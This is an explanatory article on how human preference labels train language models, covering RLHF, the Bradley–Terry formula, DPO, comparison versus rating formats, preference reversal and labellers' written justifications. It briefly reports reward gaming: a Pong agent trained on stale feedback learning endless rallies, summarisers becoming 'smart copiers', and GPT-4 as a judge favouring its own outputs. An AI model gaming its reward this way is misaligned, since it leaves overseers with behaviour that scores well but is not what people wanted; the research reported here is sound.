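# Human preference labels for training AI: ratings, explanations and label quality

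## How human preference labels train a model

A preference label is a person's recorded judgement that one output of an AI model is better than another. The person, called a labeller, is usually a contractor or a crowdworker. The labeller judges responses, which are the texts a model produces for a given prompt (the request or question put to it). Developers of chatbots and other language models (programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) collect tens of thousands of preference labels to train a model towards qualities, such as helpfulness, that nobody knows how to write down as a formula.

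*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, gives an example. The prompt is a post on the forum site Reddit by a twenty-year-old man who wants tips for his first ever date the next day. One model's summary mentions the beach and a girl he met a few days ago, and asks what to bring and what to do. Another mentions that this is his first date, that he is cycling to the beach, and that he is nervous. A labeller reads the post and the competing summaries and picks the better one. Some projects also ask for reasons. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, labellers justified each choice in 10 to 50 words. Someone who chose the second summary might write that it keeps the facts that explain why the man wants advice. Someone else could prefer the first because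 it is a little shorter and keeps the fact that the two have only just met.

### Why people judge outputs

Preference labels are used in value learning, where an AI system tries to learn what people want from evidence about them instead of following an objective that a programmer fixed in advance. The need for this is clearest in reinforcement learning, where a system tries things out and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward, which somebody has to supply. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. It is unclear what function of the robot's sensor readings would measure how well the egg is scrambled, and a rough substitute will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but only if people can do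 it, and it is hard to demonstrate movements for a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. People can still recognise good performance when they see it, which is all they need to do to compare two attempts.

Much the same is true of text. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) expect human feedback to help most where people have "complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". Summaries are a fair test of this because they can also be scored automatically. One measure, ROUGE, scores a summary by how far its wording overlaps with one written by a person. Stiennon and colleagues found that people judged summaries optimised for a learned prediction of human choices to be better than those optimised for ROUGE.

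### From choices to scores

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a language model trained on internet text, into the instruction-following InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs to compare, and a ranking of nine gives 36.

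A second network, the reward model, learned to predict those choices. To build it, the researchers took the language model, removed the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into words, and had the network put out a single number for a prompt and a response. The labels contain no such numbers, only choices, so something has to connect the two. That is the job of the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. If response A has score $r_A$ and response B has score $r_B$, the chance that a labeller prefers A is

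$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. If one scores 1 point higher, its chance is 73%. A 2-point lead gives 88%, and a 3-point lead gives 95%. The prediction depends only on the difference, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as scores of −10 and −11, and a reward of 4 has no meaning by itself. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points gives the odds of a win. Bai and colleagues equate one point of reward with about 174 Elo points.

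Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. Suppose the model scores A two points above B. If the labeller chose A, the penalty is 0.13. If the labeller chose B, the penalty is 2.13, and the pair has about seven times as much effect on the model's parameters. This larger effect lets the model learn from its mistakes, but it also gives a labeller's slip on an easy pair more influence than a correct answer would have had, since the arithmetic is the same for both.

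The formula treats labels on close calls as noisy, and the chance of a "wrong" choice shrinks towards zero as the gap between the two scores grows. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because people also misclick and lose attention on easy pairs. They assumed that one answer in ten is random, which caps the predicted preference at 95% and lowers the figure for a two-point difference from 88% to 84%. Bai and colleagues later checked the plain formula against comparisons that their reward model had not trained on. Predicted and actual rates matched very well for a model of helpfulness alone, but the predictions were slightly too close to 50% for a model of helpfulness and harmlessness together. The formula can therefore describe a group of labellers well on average, but individual labels may still be wrong, and a model can predict its labellers accurately even when they all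 make the same mistake.

### Training against the scores

In the last stage the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT went through this with about 31,000 prompts and no human labels for them at all. The quantity that training pushes up is usually the score minus a penalty:

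$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and $r$ is the reward model's score. $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model in training gives the response, and $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gave before this stage began. $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues include the penalty to keep the model from settling on one kind of answer and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

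A reward model allows a small number of human labels to guide training on many more responses. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used 5,000 human choices to train a model on two million responses, or 400 for every label. The reward model scored all of these responses in place of a human labeller. Its scores can become unreliable once the responses differ too much from the ones people saw. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training on the video game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical rallies. Collecting new comparisons during training helps prevent this, so Bai and colleagues updated their models with new labels about once a week.

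*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains a language model without a separate reward model. DPO calculates a response's reward from the language model's own probabilities. The reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model, plus a term that is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels when they are compared. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula lets a developer train the language model directly on the labelled pairs, raising the probability of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with simpler implementation and steadier training. But DPO uses the same human choices and the same formula as training with a separate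 reward model, so any flaws in those choices affect the language model directly.

### What the pipeline takes for granted

Every step after the choice takes the choice at face value. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, set out what this involves:

- The labeller has a preference about the responses.
- The task captures that preference.
- Where labellers disagree, combining their labels recovers the truth.

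These assumptions hold well enough when labellers share an understanding of what they are judging, have stable views from day to day, and use an interface that does not distort their answers. Many comparisons between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one probably meet these conditions, but questions about political neutrality, or about how much comfort to offer someone in distress, are less likely to.

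A labeller with no preference may still pick a response because the form requires an answer. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude, and in a dataset it looks the same as a considered choice.

The labelling task can also cause problems. Ziegler and colleagues told their labellers to mark down inaccurate summaries but said nothing about copying. The resulting models were what they call "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source text. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the researchers suspect that some labellers also used it as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the labels reflected a shortcut people used to get through many summaries, and the model learned it. The labellers significantly preferred these summaries to ones written by people, so a high preference rate from the same pool of labellers is poor evidence that the labels were sound.

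Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one labeller, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, so an average of their ratings may not match what any of them meant. A more basic question is whose judgement the average should represent. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labellers did not write most of the prompts and had to guess what the users wanted, and that InstructGPT learned the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them, rather than "human values" more broadly.

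### From simulated robots to chatbots

The method developed over about five years. Christiano and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, in under an hour. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They changed its style with 5,000 choices, each of the best continuation out of four, and people preferred the result to the original 86% of the time. Summaries took 60,000 choices and produced models that mostly copied from the source text. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) worked more closely with their labellers and collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries. People preferred their smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned by imitation. Ouyang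 and colleagues (2022) extended the method from one task to whatever customers typed in, and their labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Bai and colleagues (2022) applied it to open-ended conversation, with some 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the worse one. These models are long out of date. The basic pipeline has lasted better, but machines now do some of the judging.

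### Human labels in 2026

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human labels for helpfulness and used AI feedback for harmlessness. In such a scheme, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, people write a rubric, or list of criteria, and a language model compares the responses. By late 2023 two public datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, had replaced human labellers altogether with OpenAI's GPT-4. Wang and colleagues grant that this improved on careless human labelling, but note that it also limited quality. GPT-4 picked the better response 86.0% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and it favours its own responses and those of models trained to resemble it. GPT-4 is several generations old and that figure is out of date, but the limit still applies because a reward model trained on another model's labels will tend to pick up that model's errors.

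Rewards that a program can check have replaced human labels more completely in the areas where they work. Mathematics, logical reasoning and competitive programming have correct answers or tests that the code must pass, so no one needs to say which response they prefer. Wang and colleagues observe that the developers of these methods still call for human feedback elsewhere. No program can verify whether the pace or plot of a story is good. Rubrics written for a single prompt fall in between. They make part of a loose judgement checkable, but someone must first use their own judgement to decide what goes on the list.

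The labeling work left for people is harder than it used to be. HelpSteer3-Preference, which has over 40,000 samples, required annotators to have relevant degrees for the science questions and professional experience for the code. HelpSteer3-Preference also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all still hiring human specialists in 2025, even though they had the strongest models. That hiring is suggestive, but specialists do many jobs besides comparing responses, and the information is a year old.

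In 2026, developers disclose little about their preference labels. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the document describing the model's training and tests, says that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", so people do still choose between responses. The passage, reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies, also covers fair pay and safe workplaces, but gives no number of workers or labels. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, the sections on training data, crowd workers and usage policy all start on the same page. Anthropic's public summary for the earlier Opus 4.7 says that the company aims for behaviour in line with Claude's constitution, its written statement of the model's values. The summary lists synthetic data from other models among the training material, but does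 not separate the contributions of human and AI judgement. Outsiders therefore have to assess preference labels largely from datasets that someone has chosen to release, and the labels behind the leading commercial models may be better or worse than those.

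## Comparisons, ratings and rankings

The content of a preference label depends partly on the form that the labeller fills in. Some forms have room only for the better response. Others include how much better it is, a score for each response, or an ordering of several. Suppose the prompt is "Why does the Moon have phases?" and the labeller sees two responses:

- Response A: "As the Moon travels around us each month, the Earth's shadow glides slowly across its face, hiding and then revealing its light."
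- Response B: "Sun lights one half of Moon always. Moon goes round Earth so the lit half we see more of it or less, this is phases."

Response A reads well but is wrong, because the Earth's shadow causes lunar eclipses, not phases. Response B is clumsy but correct. The table shows how a labeller who cares most about accuracy might judge them in each format. The last two rows involve labellers with other standards.

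| Format | Label for A and B | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | B | Which response is better | How much better it is, and whether either is any good |
| Graded comparison | B is better (from slightly better, better, much better) | The winner and a rough strength | Whether either is any good |
| Absolute rating, 1 to 5 | A: 2, B: 3 | A level for each response | Differences smaller than one step |
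| Ratings on several attributes, 1 to 5 | A: accuracy 1, writing 5. B: accuracy 5, writing 2 | Where each response is strong or weak | How the labeller would trade one attribute for another |
| Ranking, with two more responses C and D | C, B, A, D | The order of all four | The size of the gaps |
| Tie | "About the same", from someone who weighs style and accuracy equally | No preference either way | Whether both are good, both are bad, or the labeller couldn't tell |
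| Neither is valid | Chosen by someone who requires an answer to be correct and grammatical | Both responses fail | Which one failed less badly |

A forced choice provides all the data the Bradley–Terry formula needs, but it doesn't record whether the labeller was certain or guessing. Graded comparison keeps some of this information. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the most common technique and gives the example of a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Some early language-model projects used an eight-point scale, then reduced the answers to a winner and a loser before training.

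Unlike comparisons, absolute ratings show whether a response is good in itself. They also allow training without pairs of responses. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) rescaled ratings from 1–7 to 0–1 and trained a reward model to predict them by minimizing the squared error.

When a labeller rates several attributes separately, someone else has to combine the scores, and the weights they choose can change which answer wins. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a language model rather than a person to rate truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, each from 1 to 5. In the Moon example, a plain average gives A 3 points and B 3.5. If writing counts twice as much as accuracy, the same scores give A 3.7 and B 3.

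The usual training loss requires a winner in each pair, so Bansal and colleagues discarded ties. HelpSteer3-Preference has a six-step scale with no tie option, but Wang and colleagues still got ties when they averaged opposing labels. Labellers also differ in how often they choose ties. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), an experiment on aesthetic judgements, one labeller never chose a tie and another did so for 25.7% of pairs. Labellers who chose more ties tended to agree less with the consensus, which suggests that they sometimes chose a tie when other people could see a difference.

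### What a ranking contains

Ranking four responses gives six pairwise comparisons. If a labeller ranks them C, B, A, D from best to worst, the comparisons are C over B, C over A, C over D, B over A, B over D and A over D. These comparisons aren't independent, because preferring C to B and B to A implies C over A in a ranking.

The difference can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Six independent choices can come out in $2^6 = 64$ ways, which makes 6 bits. Four responses have only $4! = 24$ possible orders, and

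$$\log_2 24 \approx 4.6 \text{ bits}$$

The other 40 patterns contain a cycle, such as C over B, B over A and A over C, which a ranking cannot express. The 4.6 bits is a maximum. If everyone can see that D is the worst, only the order of the other three is in doubt, and the ranking adds at most 2.6 bits. The gap between the number of pairs and the number of bits widens with longer lists, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs but at most 18.5 bits.

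A single mistake in a ranking can also affect several pairs. A labeller who misreads C and puts it last instead of first reverses three of the six pairs, whereas six people judging one pair each would have to make three separate mistakes to reverse as many. The number of pairs in a dataset therefore overstates how much evidence it holds if the pairs come from rankings. Bansal and colleagues, like InstructGPT's developers earlier, kept all the pairs from one prompt in a single training batch so that the reward model adjusted to them at the same time.

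Ranking four responses takes four readings, instead of the twelve needed to compare them in six separate pairs. But labellers may judge less carefully when ranking. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) had six trained labellers at Google pick the best of five summaries, then rank as many of the top summaries as they liked. Agreement on the best summary fell from an average kappa of 0.59 to 0.46 (kappa is agreement corrected for chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement). However, the ranking task also introduced a new interface, after the labellers had spent six months on the old one. Kappa reached 0.52 in the last 100 items, so unfamiliarity probably explains part of the drop.

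Another way to rank three responses is to compare two and then have someone improve the preferred one by editing it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on a family of its models, describes doing this for some prompts, which gave the order edited, chosen, rejected. Assuming the edit is an improvement, this adds two pairs, edited over chosen and edited over rejected, without another comparison.

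### How strength enters training

The usual loss treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers used four grades: significantly better, better, slightly better, and negligibly better or unsure. They then tested a loss that demands a larger gap in scores when the labeller reported a larger difference:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r_c - r_j - m(s)\big)$$

Here $r_c$ and $r_j$ are the reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The margin $m(s)$ depends on the strength $s$ that the labeller reported. If the margin is zero, this is the ordinary loss.

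Suppose a developer sets margins of 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the four grades, from weakest to strongest, and the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one. At the weakest grade the penalty is 0.13, so training changes the scores little. At "slightly better" the penalty is 0.31. At "significantly better" it is 1.31, and training pushes to widen the gap about six times as strongly as it would with no margin. Labellers can also give each response an absolute rating, and the developer can use the difference as the margin, so ratings of 5 and 2 give a margin of 3.

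The margin made Llama 2's reward model more accurate on pairs with a clear difference, and a larger margin helped further. But these are the pairs where a reward model least needs improvement. The margin also pushed scores towards two extremes, and it weakens the link between scores and probabilities. With a margin of 3, the loss penalises a 3-point lead as much as the ordinary loss penalises a tie.

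Later results are mixed. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) calculated the strength of preferences in existing data and found that adding a margin to every pair improved the reward model. Adding it only to the strongest preferences brought minor gains, and combining it with soft labels worked better for those pairs. A soft label replaces the certainty that the chosen response is better with a probability, such as 90%. A 90% label fits best when the two responses' scores differ by 2.2 points, so a soft label keeps the gap from growing without limit, whereas a margin widens it. Llama 3's developers dropped the margin because its benefit shrank as they collected more data.

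Reported strength may be more useful as a sign of which labels to trust. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated graded comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response in 73.9% of the pairs they had first marked "much better", but only 58.6% of those marked "slightly better". The researchers then tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. There were 75 comparisons in all, so the gap could be partly chance, but it is in the expected direction.

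Annotators can use the same scale differently. Wang and colleagues found that one contractor's labels clustered around "better" for one response or the other, while another's clustered near the middle. They suspect that the contractors' training differed or that one had easier prompts. If training was the cause, a margin based on these labels would carry the contractors' rating habits into the differences in reward.

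### Is comparing easier than rating?

Researchers often favour comparisons because a labeller doesn't need a stable private scale. Suppose labeller $i$ gives each response a score made up of its quality $q$ and the labeller's own leniency $b_i$. Subtracting one score from the other removes the leniency:

$$(q_A + b_i) - (q_B + b_i) = q_A - q_B$$

Leniency varies widely among labellers. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. If a strict labeller rates one response and a lenient labeller rates the other, that difference alone could produce a gap of more than a point. Labellers' individual rankings were closer to the group's when they compared pairs (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than when they gave ratings (0.71 to 0.87). But subtracting one of a labeller's scores from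 the other removes only their general leniency. A taste for long responses remains, because it affects the two scores differently.

Comparisons are usually quicker too. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), comparisons took 7.5 to 14 seconds and direct ratings took 25 to 29, although the analysis included only five people. The paper also reports half as much disengagement with comparisons, but the difference was one participant out of seven rather than two. Total time also depends on the number of judgements. Rating ten responses takes ten judgements, but comparing every pair takes 45, so a developer who needs most of those pairs may save no time.

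The gain in reliability is smaller with professional labellers. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same translators judge the same texts in three ways. The translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, and chose the better of two on a five-point scale. Choosing the better translation cost about a third less than marking errors in single translations. It raised agreement on another chance-corrected measure, Krippendorff's alpha, only from 0.22 to 0.24 for Chinese to English and from 0.23 to 0.24 for English to German.

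Marking errors side by side did better, at 0.25 and 0.36. When both translations contained the same error, translators who saw them together marked it consistently 68% of the time for Chinese to English, up from 27% when they saw them separately, and 79% of the time for English to German, up from 45%. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from treating shared errors alike, which a person can do while still examining each text in detail. Song and colleagues chose translation systems of similar quality, so these were hard comparisons.

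In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) found no clear advantage for either ratings or comparisons of chatbot responses. They had 33 graduate students evaluate 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The students rated each response from 1 to 5, and also chose the better response in each pair and said how much better it was. Agreement between students, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more, was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for graded comparisons. When the researchers used the ratings only to work out which response was better, kappa was 0.38, against 0.40 for direct comparison.

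High agreement in a comparison task can also come from easy pairs. Labellers in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) agreed on 95% of pairs, partly because many pairs contained one very good caption and one very bad one. Comparison is generally quicker than rating and removes differences in how leniently labellers score, but these experiments give little reason to expect much better agreement on close pairs.

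### When ratings and comparisons disagree

Ratings and comparisons can produce different winners from the same responses. Bansal and colleagues recruited 26 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Thirteen rated single responses from 1 to 7, and the other thirteen compared the same responses in 500 pairs. The researchers combined three people's judgements per item, then turned the ratings into preferences, so a response that scored 5 beat one that scored 4.

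The results differed in 59.4% of pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people, but the results show that 58% belongs to GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that did the same task.) Most of these mismatches were not reversals:

| Result across the two formats | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner, or a tie in both | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

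Ties were common in both formats. About 80% of ratings were 5, 6 or 7, which made ties likely, and 40.8% of rated pairs tied. In direct comparison 30.9% tied, even though labellers were told to use that option sparingly. Two responses that differ only slightly can easily tie in one format and not in the other, even if no labeller has changed their mind.

Ties explain only part of the disagreement between the formats. Among pairs with a winner in both formats, about a third had opposite winners, compared with the half expected by chance. The formats disagreed more when the responses were closer in quality. The average gap between the two ratings was 1.28 points in pairs with opposite winners and 1.58 in pairs with the same winner.

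Different people did the rating and the comparing, so some of the disagreement between formats comes from differences between people. Bansal and colleagues measured this for comparisons by checking one labeller against the majority of three others. They counted a match as 1 and a tie against a winner as a half, which gave 62.7% agreement. The same rule applied to the table above gives 63.1% agreement between formats. Changing the format therefore produced no more disagreement than changing the labeller, although the figure for formats uses combined labels, which should vary less than one person's.

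Dsouza and Kovatchev removed this problem by giving each student the same items in both formats, at different times and in a new order. Each student's preferences matched across the two formats 60% of the time, or 88% if a tie counts as compatible with either winner. The formats produced opposite winners in the remaining 12% or so of cases, close to the 14% in the earlier experiment. Two different students comparing the same pair matched 59% of the time, about as often as one student matched across formats.

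Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the formats may measure different things. Their best evidence is that most items that divided labellers in one format didn't divide them in the other. But they didn't have students repeat the same format, so the 60% also reflects ordinary inconsistency. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose the same side only 68.0% of the time when the form stayed the same. The two studies used different people and material, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the format accounts for only part of the mismatch.

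The feedback format can also affect which trained model appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses from a small language model. When people compared the results with a reference model's responses, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people gave ratings instead, the comparison-trained model's gain was 4.3 points and the rating-trained model's was 5. That 0.7-point difference is too small to show that the ranking reversed, and the models are several generations old. Still, the comparison-trained model's large lead disappeared when the evaluation format changed, so a developer who trains and tests with the same format may overestimate the improvement.

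### Preference reversal

People's answers can be consistent within each of two formats but contradict each other across formats. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, gave people pairs of bets in which one bet offered a high chance of a modest prize and the other a lower chance of a larger prize. People chose the bet they preferred from each pair, and later put a price on each bet separately. Those who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the other.

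In an interview after the experiment, Lichtenstein questioned a student about these two bets:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | His bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 11/36 to win 1,600 points | 25/36 to lose 150 points | 500, 650, 550 |
| Bet B | 35/36 to win 400 points | 1/36 to lose 100 points | 400, 400, 400 |

The bets are worth almost the same on average, about 385 points for A and 386 for B. The student chose B all three times but bid more for A all three times. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said yes. Repeating either task alone would have made him look reliable, and the contradiction appeared only when she compared his bids with his choices.

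Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversal to how people work out their answers. To price a bet, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it down for the risk. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the prize matters less and the chance of winning can matter more. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas, so it wasn't limited to laboratory students.

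Something similar may happen with AI responses. In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, the prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling, with strict rules on its length and wording. Both responses broke the rules. One was short and plain, and its raters gave it 4, 4 and 5 out of 7. The other was a long story about two people and an orange, and its raters gave it 2, 1 and 2, mostly for breaking the rules. Yet two of the three people who compared the responses preferred the story. One of them liked that it made a riddle out of the task and found the short response "kind of boring". People may check a response against the instructions when they see it alone, but look for differences when they see two together. Since both responses broke the rules, rule-breaking didn't set them apart.

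This example shows how a format can change what a labeller looks for. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of research on such effects to argue that people often construct a preference on the spot from cues in the task. If so, a developer can't recover a labeller's "real" preference just by finding the right format, because the format helped to produce the preference. The example doesn't show a reversal within one person, since different people gave the scores and the choices. It also doesn't establish which qualities each format favours, since the paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, with raters favouring denser responses and comparers favouring accuracy.

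### How instructions define "better"

A form's wording matters less if labellers know what they are supposed to judge. In the Moon example, one developer might write, "Choose the more accurate response. Consider style only if both are equally accurate," which makes B the correct label. Another might write, "Choose the better-written response. Someone else will check the facts," which makes A correct. The same careful person could follow each instruction and give different labels without changing their mind about either response.

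If a developer puts these two labels into one dataset without the instructions, the reward model trains on contradictory data. With equal numbers of each label, the Bradley–Terry formula fits best when A and B have the same score, although no labeller thought they were equally good. More labels would only make that estimate more certain.

Instructions range from open to highly specific. Dsouza and Kovatchev left "quality" undefined to encourage personal interpretations, so some of the disagreement they measured came from the task's design. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which studied how chatbots use what they remember about a person, also used an open instruction. Participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive, without any suggestion that more personal answers were better. A stricter instruction might have produced more agreement, but it would have told participants which answers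 to prefer, which is what the researchers wanted to learn from them.

Wang and colleagues gave labellers more specific instructions where the task needed them. Labellers had to mark down responses in the wrong language and check whether code had enough comments to be readable. A reward model trained on those labels may learn to favour commented code because of the instructions, regardless of what an individual programmer would have chosen.

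Giving labellers a list of criteria helps less if the criteria aren't ranked by importance. Bansal and colleagues told both groups to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, along with their own judgement. A labeller could follow that guidance and still choose either response about the Moon, because A is more coherent and B is more accurate.

Developers can ask labellers to compare texts on each quality separately. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), labellers compared 30 pairs of texts on a five-level scale, once for how well each text followed the constraints and once for overall writing quality. A well-written text that breaks the constraints can then lose the first comparison and win the second. A developer who wants a single reward still has to decide how much weight to give each answer, but can change the weights later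 without collecting new labels.

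## Written explanations of a choice

A label that prefers Response B in the Moon example doesn't show whether the labeller noticed the mistake in Response A. Someone who knows what causes eclipses would choose B, but so might someone who dislikes flowery writing or someone who clicked at random. To learn more, developers ask labellers to write something down. These explanations come in several forms:

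| Kind | What a labeller might write about the Moon responses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Short justification | "B is better because A confuses phases with eclipses." | How much any other difference counted |
| Critique of one response | "A reads well, but the Earth's shadow doesn't cause phases." | Whether the other response is any better |
| Marked error | Highlights "the Earth's shadow" and tags it as a serious factual error | What is good about the response |
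| Corrected response | "As the Moon travels around us each month, we see more or less of its sunlit half." | Which of the changes mattered most |
| Weighted criterion | "Blames the Earth's shadow for the phases: −9" | Whether the labeller applied it when choosing |

A justification is quick to write but applies only to the pair of responses it explains. A criterion takes more thought, but a developer can apply it to any response to the same prompt, including ones that no labeller has seen. A corrected response doesn't state a reason, so the developer has to infer it from the edits.

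Developers use explanations to check that the labeller did the work, to learn what people value in a response, and to give a model more to learn from than the choice alone. A reviewer checking the work needs claims that can be compared with the responses, while a researcher studying what drives preferences needs the labeller's real reasons. In training, a reason could be useful if it points to a relevant difference between the responses, even if the labeller never thought of it.

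### Checking the labeller

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier NVIDIA dataset than the one in the previous sections. It was the first public general-purpose preference dataset with justifications written by people. One sample prompt in its guidelines asks for a list of four ways to increase oxygen emissions, with lower-case letters as item markers. According to the sample justification, Response 2 used capital letters and got its facts about respiration wrong. A reviewer can check both claims in a minute without having an opinion about which response is better.

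Justifications can also show that a label overstates the labeller's preference. The form for this dataset had no option for a tie, because the researchers wanted labellers to look harder for differences. Some labellers picked a winner as required, then wrote that the two responses were equally good.

Researchers can also check labels by asking labellers to judge the reasons given for them. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026) uses a dataset in which four people labelled about 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label in a sentence. In a second round, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, plausibly supported its label. If a labeller rejects their own reason on a second reading, the label was probably a mistake. If two people give opposite labels and everyone accepts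 both reasons, the sentences probably allow both readings.

Labellers are hard to identify from a single explanation. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained a program to identify which of the four labellers had written an explanation in the same dataset. The program was right about 57% of the time with a single explanation and 96% with a group of 50, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of what a person writes about an item reflects the item, and the person's own pattern becomes clear only across many items.

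Some of that pattern is writing style. A simpler program that used features such as length, negation and quotation identified the writer of a single explanation 50% of the time. A reviewer could therefore recognise a labeller's writing without learning anything about how they judge. Recognising the writing might still help to enforce rules. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues barred labellers from using language models, and a sudden change in someone's explanations could suggest that they had started to use one. Chen and colleagues didn't test this use.

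### What labellers cite

The HelpSteer2-Preference labellers first rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better response and explained why, in about four sentences on average. Wang and colleagues had a language model read the justifications and answer yes or no to whether each one discussed each of 24 factors. They put the factors into three groups:

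| Group | Examples, with the share of justifications that mention them | Share for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the five rated qualities | Informative (63.7%), well written (38.0%), relevant (36.7%) | 90.1% |
| Style | Engaging (2.7%), friendly (1.4%), persuasive (1.0%) | 5.9% |
| Similarity to the prompt | Matches the user's writing style (1.0%), agrees with the user's stated views (0.3%) | 1.4% |

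Earlier research found that style and agreement with the user considerably influence people's judgements. Wang and colleagues take the low figures here as a sign that their guidance kept labellers focused on the substance of the responses.

The figures don't establish this. The guidelines told labellers to put instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and the labellers had just rated five similar qualities. Nobody had told them that friendliness was a good reason to prefer a response, so a labeller who liked one for its friendliness would have had good reason to call it clear and helpful instead.

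The grouping may also overstate how much the labellers cared about substance. "Well written", "structured" and "concise" all count towards the 90.1%, so a labeller who cared mostly about polish would be included. The researchers analysed only one justification per task, from a labeller whose choice matched the overall result, so reasons for minority choices are missing. The percentages also depend on the counting method. A search for words such as "helpful" and "useful" found helpfulness in 11.0% of justifications, while the language model found it in 77.5%.

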